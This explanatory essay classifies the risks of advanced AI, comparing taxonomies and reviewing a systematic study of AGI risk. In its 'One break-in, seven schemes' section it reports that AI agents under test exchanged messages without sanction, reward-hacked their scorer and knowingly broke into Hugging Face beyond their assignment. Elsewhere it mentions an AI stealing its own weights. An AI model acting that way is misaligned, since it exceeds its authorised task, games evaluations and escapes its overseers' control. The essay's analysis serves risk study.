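# The risks of advanced AI: how they are classified and whether safety receives enough attention

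## What do "advanced AI", "risk" and "safety" mean here?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm in several ways. Criminals already use it for fraud and cyberattacks, and systems sometimes fail in unintended ways. Many researchers also fear that people could lose control of AI systems that become more capable than humans. Researchers have classified these risks in dozens of ways, and many say that developers put far more effort into making AI capable than into making it safe. Judging the classifications or that complaint requires attention to definitions, because researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "risk" and "safety" in different senses, and a count or ranking can change depending on which sense is used.

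### AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one job. General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does many, from translation to programming. "Advanced AI" is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that may follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks.

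Researchers have long disagreed about how to define intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions. In their systematic review of the field, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) found "strong AI", "high-level machine intelligence", "artificial superintelligence" and several other terms for machines at or above the human level. They used "AGI" for all of them, so their review treats superintelligence as a kind of AGI.

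Much of the apparent disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive comes from differing definitions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Surveys of experts often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which the paper explains as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, collects several competing definitions. OpenAI has described AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. For the computer scientist François Chollet, an AGI would learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, above all on problems it had never met. A program that did most office jobs well, but only after training on millions of examples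 of each, would meet OpenAI's description but not Chollet's.

"Human level" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks to test or how to combine the results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) answer part of this objection in *A Definition of AGI* by making their choices explicit. They compare AI with a well-educated adult, divide intelligence into ten abilities taken from a standard psychological theory, and give each ability a tenth of the total score. Only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are still a choice, and someone who cared mainly about economic effects would weight the abilities differently.

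Popular usage also confuses how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, though the two can vary separately. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), cites the pocket calculator as a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems on which chatbots run, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now mean superintelligence when they speak of AGI.

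By late 2026, AI is capable enough that the definition has become a practical question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the independent evaluator METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure. One recent test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goals and rules without written instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The test's makers warn that even a near-perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI.

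Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of Astra. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Ben Goertzel, who helped found AGI research, told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, based on much weaker models. Commercial interest makes the term even less clear. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that each tends to reflect what the company's own model does best.

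When studying risk, a system's abilities matter more than whether it is called AGI. A system could help a novice develop a biological weapon without meeting any definition of AGI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule that out. The label still matters when comparing studies, because authors use it for different systems. One may use "AGI risk" to mean the risk from a machine that redesigns itself beyond human understanding, while another may mean the risk from a somewhat better chatbot, so they will naturally disagree about how bad things could get.

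### Risk, hazard and harm

Safety engineers have a settled definition of risk. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Bengio and colleagues define AI risk in nearly the same words.

Suppose one AI system has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 50 people, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an average of 5 deaths a year for the first system and 100 for the second, so the rarer event is the larger risk. But if the estimated probability of the disaster was a hundred times too high, the second system's average falls to 1 death a year, and the first system becomes the larger risk. Disputes about advanced AI are often about estimates like this,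 because there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate the probability. Where data are missing, OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, calls in its risk lexicon for expert judgment, along with the reasons for the estimate and a statement of how uncertain it is.

Multiplication is a convention, and some people would give the million deaths more weight than it does. Researchers therefore often treat extreme cases separately. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, though the threshold varies between studies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

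In everyday speech, people use "risk" to mean the danger, the accident or the damage. Distinguishing these makes it much easier to see how to address each one. The OPSS lexicon defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. An AI model that can write working attack code is a hazard. If a criminal gang used the code to shut down a hospital's computers, the shutdown would be an event. The harm would be patients missing treatment and some of them dying.

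Each link calls for different measures. The developer can make the attack less likely by training the model to refuse such requests or by checking who is using it. The hospital can divide its network into sealed sections and keep backups offline, which doesn't stop the gang but limits the harm to patients. Lists of AI risks often mix these links together. For example, a list might have separate entries for "a race between companies" (a background condition), "loss of control" (an event) and "extinction" (a harm). A single disaster could involve all three, so anyone adding up the entries would count it three times.

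### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of risks sorts them into named categories by a stated principle. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identifying hazards and then estimating the likelihood and severity of the harm. Taxonomies help mainly with identification. They give assessors a checklist that makes gaps easier to notice and a shared vocabulary for comparing findings. They don't include probabilities, so a category with forty entries may carry less risk than a category with one.

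A good taxonomy needs boundaries clear enough that two people sorting the same case separately put it in the same category, but such boundaries are hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI spreads through society and the economy. If a swindler talks a chatbot out of its safeguards and has it write convincing letters to pensioners, the swindler's intent points to malicious use, but the failed safeguard points to malfunction. Classifying the case requires a rule about which fact takes priority. Taxonomies can also define the same term differently. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. An attack with a pathogen that such a model helped to design could be a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Bengio and colleagues would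 classify it as malicious use.

A taxonomy should also have a place for every risk within its scope and make that scope clear. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. A reader who saw only the list of categories could easily mistake the omission for a judgment that those risks are small.

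The last test of the categories is whether they help anyone decide who should act, and the AI Act's do this well. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe it, the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and sets rules for each. It bans social scoring. Companies that supply hiring software must meet strict requirements, chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and makers of spam filters have few duties or none. These levels would tell an engineer very little about why a system went wrong. Regulators and engineers need different things from a taxonomy, so having many taxonomies does not by itself show that the field is confused.

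### Capability work, safety work, risk management and governance

Capability work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems able to do more. In one technique, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming, and adjust the model to make correct answers more likely.

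Safety work aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In safety fine-tuning, developers train a model further after its initial training, using data such as examples of an assistant declining to explain how to build a weapon.

Much research can be counted as either capability work or safety work. For example, language models sometimes make up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to avoid this as part of general intelligence, while Bengio and colleagues list made-up information among the malfunctions. Reducing this fault is therefore capability work by the first account and safety work by the second. It is also unclear how much the term "safety" covers. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Read strictly, that excludes their own third category, systemic risks, so a study of how AI affects employment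 would not count as safety work. Any figure for safety's share of research depends on how these terms are defined.

Risk management means routinely identifying, estimating and reducing risks, then checking the result. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their most visible risk management product is the safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. For instance, a company might commit to withholding a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until stronger safeguards are ready. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

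Governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. For example, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented risk-management process, including testing, throughout the life of the product. Governance and risk management can still fail separately, since a strict law may rely on tests that miss the danger and a company may manage risk carefully where no law requires it.

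### Three questions behind the charge of neglect

People who say that AI safety is neglected may mean that only a small share of effort goes to safety, that this share, whatever its size, is not enough, or that risk management and governance are inadequate. McLean and colleagues move between these claims within a few pages. They cite a 2017 survey in which most AGI projects showed no identifiable engagement with safety, and they also describe risk management and regulation as lagging behind even the narrow AI of the time. These statements could both be true, but they need different evidence.

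Safety's share of AI work depends on whether researchers count papers, staff, money or computing power, and there is no reason to expect these measures to agree. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for computing, whereas some valuable safety research needs little more than a few people and access to a finished model. A company could therefore devote a respectable share of its staff to safety but only a tiny share of its computing power.

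Whether risk management and governance are adequate depends on how well they work, which can't be determined from a percentage. Bengio and colleagues judge current risk-management techniques to be "improving but insufficient". One reason they give is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Doubling a company's testing budget would not necessarily fix this problem.

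A small share of researchers working on safety does not by itself show that safety is neglected. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers, 5 of them in safety, to 1,000 researchers, 25 of them in safety. Safety's share has halved, from 5% to 2.5%, but five times as many people work on it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much safety work the new systems require. The falling share is harmless if 25 people can deal with the larger field's hazards, but even a constant share might be too little if the hazards have grown as fast as the field or faster.

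Bengio and colleagues describe the known funding for societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm caused by AI, as small relative to total investment in AI and limited relative to the potential scale of the risks. Only the second comparison, between effort and danger, supports a claim of neglect. It is also much harder to establish, because it requires estimating the risk and the extent to which more money would reduce it. A small share of investment is still a reason to investigate. It becomes strong evidence of neglect when someone can identify useful safety work that nobody is doing and that would cost less than the harm it would prevent.

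According to the OPSS lexicon, whether a risk is tolerable depends on society's current values, and people usually tolerate more risk when the benefits are large and the risk seems well controlled. Two people could therefore accept the same estimates of safety's share and of the chance of a disaster but disagree about whether the safety effort is enough, because one expects AI to cure diseases and the other expects it mainly to enrich a few companies.

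## By what principles can the risks be sorted?

Researchers sort the risks of AI by asking different questions. Some ask when a system became dangerous and what made it so. Others ask who built it and what they intended, how capable it was, or whether the harm came suddenly or built up over years. The choice of question matters because each one tends to direct attention to a different person or institution that could have prevented the harm.

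### Origin and timing

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), one of the earliest systematic attempts, sorts the risks by when a system became dangerous and what caused it. The system can become dangerous before or after deployment, meaning its release into use. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself. Together, the two stages and four causes give eight categories. A programmer sabotaging an unfinished system is a deliberate act before deployment. A hacker reversing one sign in the objective of a cancer-curing system, so that it is made to maximise cancer cases, is a deliberate act after deployment. A cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit of memory in a working system is an environmental cause.

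Yampolskiy used the grid to argue that deliberately malevolent AI was a bigger problem than poor design, which was what most safety researchers worried about at the time. His reason was that a malicious designer can build in any of the other faults on purpose.

As *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out, the grid covers every path regardless of its likelihood or the damage it would do. The cosmic ray and an AI that astronomers extract from an alien radio signal therefore each get a cell, just as bad design does. Yampolskiy also concedes that most of the problems fit several cells, and lists each one where it seems most likely to occur. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large collection of published AI risks, still used the grid as the starting point for its own causal scheme, partly because the grid was simple and clearly defined.

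### Type of cause

By the late 2010s many writers on AI policy divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly those with a malicious motive. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. An investigator who looks only for a culprit or a faulty component may never ask why the situation became dangerous.

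They therefore add a structural perspective. The test is whether the risk would have fallen much if one person had behaved differently. If not, the cause lies in the incentives and circumstances that everyone faced. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country can deter a first strike as long as enough of its missiles and submarines would survive to retaliate. If AI made those weapons easier to find, a government in a crisis might feel pressure to attack before it lost them. If it attacked, AI would have helped to start a war even though nobody misused it, no system failed and perhaps no AI took part in the fighting.

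Structure can also make ordinary accidents more likely. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it had detected the victim early enough to brake, investigators found, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A law that deterred such shortcuts might have helped, as might better engineers.

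Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure as an extra perspective on any case. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a third category, for risks in which structural causes are especially important, would have vague boundaries.

Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, one reader took Krueger to mean that much of the danger may come from carelessness, which is too blameworthy to be an accident but not deliberate enough to be misuse. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People describe the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about the word as engineers use it, but the exchange shows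 how easily people can read a label for a cause as a judgment about fault.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give organisations a category of their own. They name four sources of catastrophe:

- **Malicious use** is the intentional cause. Their remedies include better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.
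- **An AI race** is the structural cause, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. They propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- **Organisational risks** are the accidental cause. A developer might leak a model or suppress internal warnings, and the remedies are audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
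- **Rogue AIs** are the internal cause, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not choose. This source needs a larger share of technical research than the others.

These causes resemble Yampolskiy's four quite closely, although the "environment" now consists of rivals instead of cosmic rays. Naming the organisation is an improvement, because it covers the careless company that Krueger's reader had in mind. However, the four sources don't sort disasters into separate groups, because one disaster can have several sources. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one that involves three of the four, in which a company cuts back on security because of a race and its model leaks to someone malicious.

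Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by the remedies they call for. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. These two need different defences because the adversary is a person in misuse and the AI in misalignment. A mistake is harm that the AI does not foresee. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance and burns it out. Structural risks involve several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This definition of structural risks is recognisably the test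 from 2019, and Dafoe is a co-author of the paper.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it includes an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, which makes misalignment hard to distinguish from a mistake. They set aside two of their four areas, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and they consider structural risks much harder for a developer to address because these often require new norms or institutions. That is reasonable in a developer's research plan, but a government that copied the plan would leave out structural risks, which most need government action. The definition of misuse covers only harm that the developer does not want, so a developer who builds an AI weapon on purpose has no clear place in the classification.

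Bengio and colleagues use broader categories. Their malfunctions category includes both unreliable answers and loss of control, which Shah and colleagues would mostly divide between mistakes and misalignment. The broader category has the advantage of not requiring anyone to establish what an AI system "knew", but it groups an invented footnote with a system that resists being shut down. Their category of systemic risks, however, is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure. In the 2026 edition it has one chapter on labour markets and one on human autonomy, so a war caused by AI weakening deterrence would not obviously belong in either.

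### Responsibility

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by who created the technology and what they expected. It borrows its method from fault trees, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. If every fork covers all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. The tree starts with AI having caused harm on the scale of a whole society, then branches on five questions.

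1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
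5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell illustrate several types with short stories. In one, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about their friends, and over the years a large part of the population becomes anxious and easily offended. The company wanted a large effect and expected a good one, so the harm is Type 3. If the managers had known about the harm and carried on because the product made money, it would have been Type 4. Type 3 calls for better measurement of how users are doing, and Type 4 for outside audits and enforceable standards.

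Type 1 is the tree's most distinctive category. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single company caused it. In a longer, imagined example, competing firms automate their management, then trade increasingly with one another because automated partners are faster. Eventually they form a self-sufficient network that no longer needs people and uses up the resources people depend on. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines smaller versions of the problem, such as an electricity market where AI trading agents follow one another and make prices swing, or tacitly collude. Such behaviour arises from the interaction between agents, so a tester who examined each agent alone might find nothing wrong.

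Yampolskiy's grid has no good place for these cases. Critch and Russell criticise it for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, when many AI systems with different makers and objectives may be involved. They also acknowledge that covering every case does not by itself make their own classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

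Their tree has two practical weaknesses. First, its questions depend on what the creators expected, which outsiders can seldom verify and which a company facing blame has an incentive to understate. Second, it is unclear where theft and repurposing belong. The fifth question is about the creators, and the tree lists an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. But Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponisation is a delivery-drone program that somebody else adapts to carry explosives. Such a case could go under either heading, although the tree is designed to give every case exactly one.

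### Severity, stage and pace

Harms can also be ranked by size, which none of the schemes so far does. The European Union's AI Act ranks uses of AI this way, in four levels. The risk researchers Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger combine severity with the stage of AI development. They consider only global catastrophes and sort them by how advanced the AI is at the time: before it begins to improve itself, during a rapid rise in which it escapes its makers' restrictions, or after it has taken over and begun to carry out flawed goals. Different dangers dominate at each stage, so they think safety measures have to fit the stage. A safeguard against people who misuse a limited system would do little against a superintelligence. The scheme is most useful to readers who expect AI to develop through these stages. It is less useful for catastrophes in which no AI ever makes that rapid rise.

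The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), sorts existential risks by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically one in which an uncontrollable superintelligence overpowers humanity. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, if AI-written propaganda had destroyed trust in a country's elections and repeated cyberattacks had worn down its power grid, a financial crisis it would once have survived could bring it down. Critch and Russell compare this kind of harm to lead in food, which does its damage over years of meals that each contain too little to notice.

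If the accumulative view is right, a regulator who watches only for a dangerous superintelligence will miss much of the danger, and work on present-day harms also reduces existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists accumulative risk among several independent catastrophic risks, and argues that building an aligned AGI would not address them all. But almost any harm from AI could count as a contribution to a future collapse. Unless someone can estimate how much each harm weakens society, the category gives little guidance on which harms to address first.

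### One break-in, seven schemes

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The test's designers had accidentally given many of them an impossible task. These agents looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. OpenAI's *Hugging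 Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

The table shows where the break-in seems to belong under seven of the schemes, and who would have the first duty to act if that classification were right.

| Scheme | Where the break-in belongs | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | The model's designers |
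| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, possibly with structural causes | Engineers, and regulators if competition encouraged shortcuts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Researchers on AI control, company managers and auditors |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | The developer, through training, monitoring and limits on access |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | The developer and those who test its models |
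| Critch and Russell | "Bigger than expected", had the harm reached a whole society | The developer, by predicting and limiting the system's impact |
| Kasirzadeh | A contribution to accumulative risk | Public bodies that track harm across companies |

The developer appears in most rows, so the schemes have more in common than their terms suggest. They differ on what the developer should have done instead, and on whether anyone else needs to act.

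Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under malicious use. But no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so by their definitions it was a malfunction, and a reader who looked up "cyberattacks" in their table of contents would turn to the wrong part of the report. The distinction hardly matters to the victim, since a company has to keep intruders out whether or not a person sent them. It matters a great deal for prevention, because checking users' identities, a standard defence against malicious customers, would not have helped here.

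Under Shah and colleagues' classification, the break-in counts as misalignment because the agents recognised the limits of their task. If they had thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise, the break-in would have been a mistake, and clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent another. Misalignment requires further measures, including safeguards that treat the AI as an employee who may be working against the company. Yampolskiy, however, uses "by mistake" to mean an error by the designers. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, because people set impossible tasks and the agents responded in a way they recognised as out of bounds.

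The involvement of several agents is harder to classify. METR judged that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, which is what Darius and colleagues mean by a risk that emerges from interaction. But Shah and colleagues would not call the break-in a structural risk if OpenAI could have stopped it with better isolation. Yampolskiy mentions groups of AIs that become dangerous although each member is safe, but lists them under "independently, after deployment". That category fits the agents' cooperation but not the prototype, which was never released to the public. The distinction between before and after deployment has become less useful now that an unreleased model can do damage outside the laboratory.

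It is still unclear whether the company or the wider industry was at fault. The investigators examined mainly one week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. The evidence for misalignment is therefore much stronger than the evidence about organisational failure, and there is almost no evidence about whether competition played a part. The cause may extend beyond one company, because METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the same thing keeps happening at rival companies, reforming one of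 them won't be enough. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

In Critch and Russell's tree, the classification of the OpenAI case depends on how the second question is read. OpenAI is a unified creator, and the second question is whether it expected a major impact on society. If the question covers only the prototype, which OpenAI did not plan to release, the answer is no and the case is Type 2, where Critch and Russell also put leaks from laboratories. But the company certainly expects its models in general to change society. If the question covers those, and OpenAI also foresaw a substantial risk, the case moves on to Type 4, willful indifference. That is a much graver charge, and the evidence so far does not establish it. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unsanctioned message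 boards during training since May. How far this supports the charge depends on when staff found out and what they did about it.

Schemes that sort by severity would rank the incident low, since it was nowhere near a global catastrophe. But one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one. Ranking events by the damage they did can therefore hide what they revealed about future systems.

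A scheme for testers would describe the same behaviour in more detail. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) sort risks by what the model does, using seven categories such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They built more than 1,000 test scenarios from these categories and found risky behaviour at rates from about 14% to 73% across 11 models. The agents' conduct fits at least reward hacking and evaluation gaming (manipulating safety tests). These labels would help an engineer design the next test, but would do little to help a regulator decide whether to step in.

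### Exclusive or overlapping categories?

Categories overlap partly because disasters usually have several causes. The break-in required impossible tasks, agents willing to go beyond their assignment and barriers that failed. Removing any one of these might have prevented it, so the facts alone don't determine which was "the" cause. Categories also overlap because intention comes in degrees. Someone who suspected a problem and did not look into it falls between the innocent engineer and the saboteur.

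A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until developers have such methods, a team that works only on misalignment may report progress while the total risk stays the same or rises.

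Mutually exclusive categories are most useful when people need to count. Suppose a regulator receives 100 incident reports and gives each a single label, say 60 malfunctions and 40 cases of misuse. The regulator can then track each category's share from year to year. If 30 of the reports may carry both labels, the totals might be 75 and 55, which add up to 130 although there are only 100 reports. Exclusive categories that also cover every possibility, like the endpoints of a fault tree, make it harder to overlook a kind of danger. They can also make it harder to evade responsibility, because each case goes to one office.

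The drawback is that someone has to choose one label and drop the others. If officials had classified the Uber crash only as an accident, they might have demanded better sensors but left the engineers under the same pressure to disable the brakes.

Shah and colleagues accept overlap for this reason, and state that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. A defender would want protection against both the AI and the criminal, and deciding which of them was responsible would not help. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) argues more generally that overlap helps designers who take each pathway to disaster in turn and list the safeguards against it. They consider the same problems more than once, so they are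 more likely to notice a safeguard they missed the first time.

It is better to let risk categories overlap when they are used to design defences, because a duplicated safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one and the categories don't need to add up to 100%. Overlap does more harm in statistics and legal duties, since it inflates totals and lets each party point to another's share of the blame.

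Investigators can avoid much of the conflict by answering several separate questions about each case instead of choosing one label for it. *The AI risk repository* does this by recording who or what caused a risk, whether intentionally, and when. The answers to any one question can be mutually exclusive while the case as a whole keeps all its causes. For the break-in, investigators would record that AI agents acted without an order to attack Hugging Face, that the agents recognised the limits of their task, and that most of the activity came from an unreleased model. They would enter "unknown" for competitive pressure, and so would know what to look for next.

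## What did the systematic review of AGI risks find?

McLean and colleagues gathered published journal articles on the risks of AGI and grouped the dangers they found there into six categories. Yampolskiy, Critch and Russell, and most of the others instead began with a principle and sorted the risks by it. Only 16 articles met the review's criteria, and half of those were philosophical discussions, so the review is a much better guide to what scholars feared in 2020 than to how likely those fears were to come true.

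### How they chose the articles

A systematic review follows rules fixed in advance, so that others can repeat it. McLean and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard set of reporting guidelines for such reviews. They assumed that people will eventually build AGI. On 26 August 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database for five phrases, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI", combined with words such as "risk", "safety" and "threat".

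The review included only peer-reviewed journal articles in English that focused on the risks of AI at or above the human level. It excluded conference papers, books, editorials, earlier reviews and preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them). It also excluded articles that dealt only with algorithms or only with when AGI might arrive.

The search produced 136 records, and 97 remained after the reviewers removed duplicates. They ruled out 80 of these based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 17 in full and kept 11. They then checked the bibliographies of the eligible articles, examined 18 more candidates and added 5, for a total of 16.

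Nearly a third of the final set came from bibliographies, which suggests that the search phrases missed a good deal of relevant work. McLean and colleagues list "high-level machine intelligence" and "superintelligent agent" among the terms that authors use for such systems, but searched for neither. They searched for "technological explosion", although the usual term, which they use themselves, is "intelligence explosion". Checking bibliographies makes up for some of these gaps, but it favours work that the same circle of authors already cites. The reviewers also departed from their own rules at least once, by citing a book chapter for Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals for making AGI friendlier, though a journal had published a version two years earlier.

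### The six categories

The table gives the six categories, with the last column using the distinction between hazards, events and harms.

| Category | What it covers | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | Failure to confine or control an AGI, during development or afterwards | Event |
| Unsafe goals | People fail to give an AGI safe goals, or it fails to make them safe as it improves itself | Hazard |
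| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first leads to poor-quality, unsafe systems and political conflict | Background condition |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI has no human morals, has the wrong ones or cannot reason about them | Hazard |
| Inadequate management | Existing risk management and law cannot cope with AGI | Missing safeguard |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole, including its suffering | Harm |

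The categories mix causes, failures and outcomes, so one disaster could belong in all six. "Existential risks" is the least informative category because it describes how bad the result would be but not how it would happen.

Two of the hazards, unsafe goals and poor ethics, are also hard to tell apart. McLean and colleagues imagine an AGI that has the task of eradicating cancer and finds it more efficient to kill the people who are genetically prone to it. One reader would blame an unsafe goal, because "eradicate cancer" did not say that patients should survive. Another would blame poor ethics, because a system with any moral sense would have understood that without being told. An engineer might respond to either diagnosis in much the same way.

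McLean and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 articles fall into each category, so their list can't show which risks researchers discussed most, let alone which are most serious.

### What kind of evidence the articles offer

Eight of the 16 articles are philosophical discussions. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, proposed an "Oracle AI" that could only answer questions, and Sotala and Gloor considered futures with enough suffering to be worse than extinction. Five use models, including one by Naudé and Dimitri that treats the race to build AGI as a contest. Two assess existing standards and law. The last is a survey in which Chen and Lee asked university students in Taiwan how they expected advanced AI to affect twelve professions, self-driving vehicles and smart homes.

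None of the 16 teams could have observed an AGI, because none existed. That isn't a fault in their work, but it limits what a review of it can establish. Philosophical argument can expose a gap in a safeguard or show that a reassuring assumption is false, but it can't establish how likely the gap is to harm people. A model's conclusions are only as good as its assumptions, and a survey of students measures opinion. Sixteen articles that warn of escape do not count as sixteen pieces of evidence that escape will happen, particularly when their authors have read one another's work.

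McLean and colleagues are fairly positive about the models, which they think can already inform decisions about AGI. The fault tree, which they single out for its breadth, shows how much the models can inform those decisions.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

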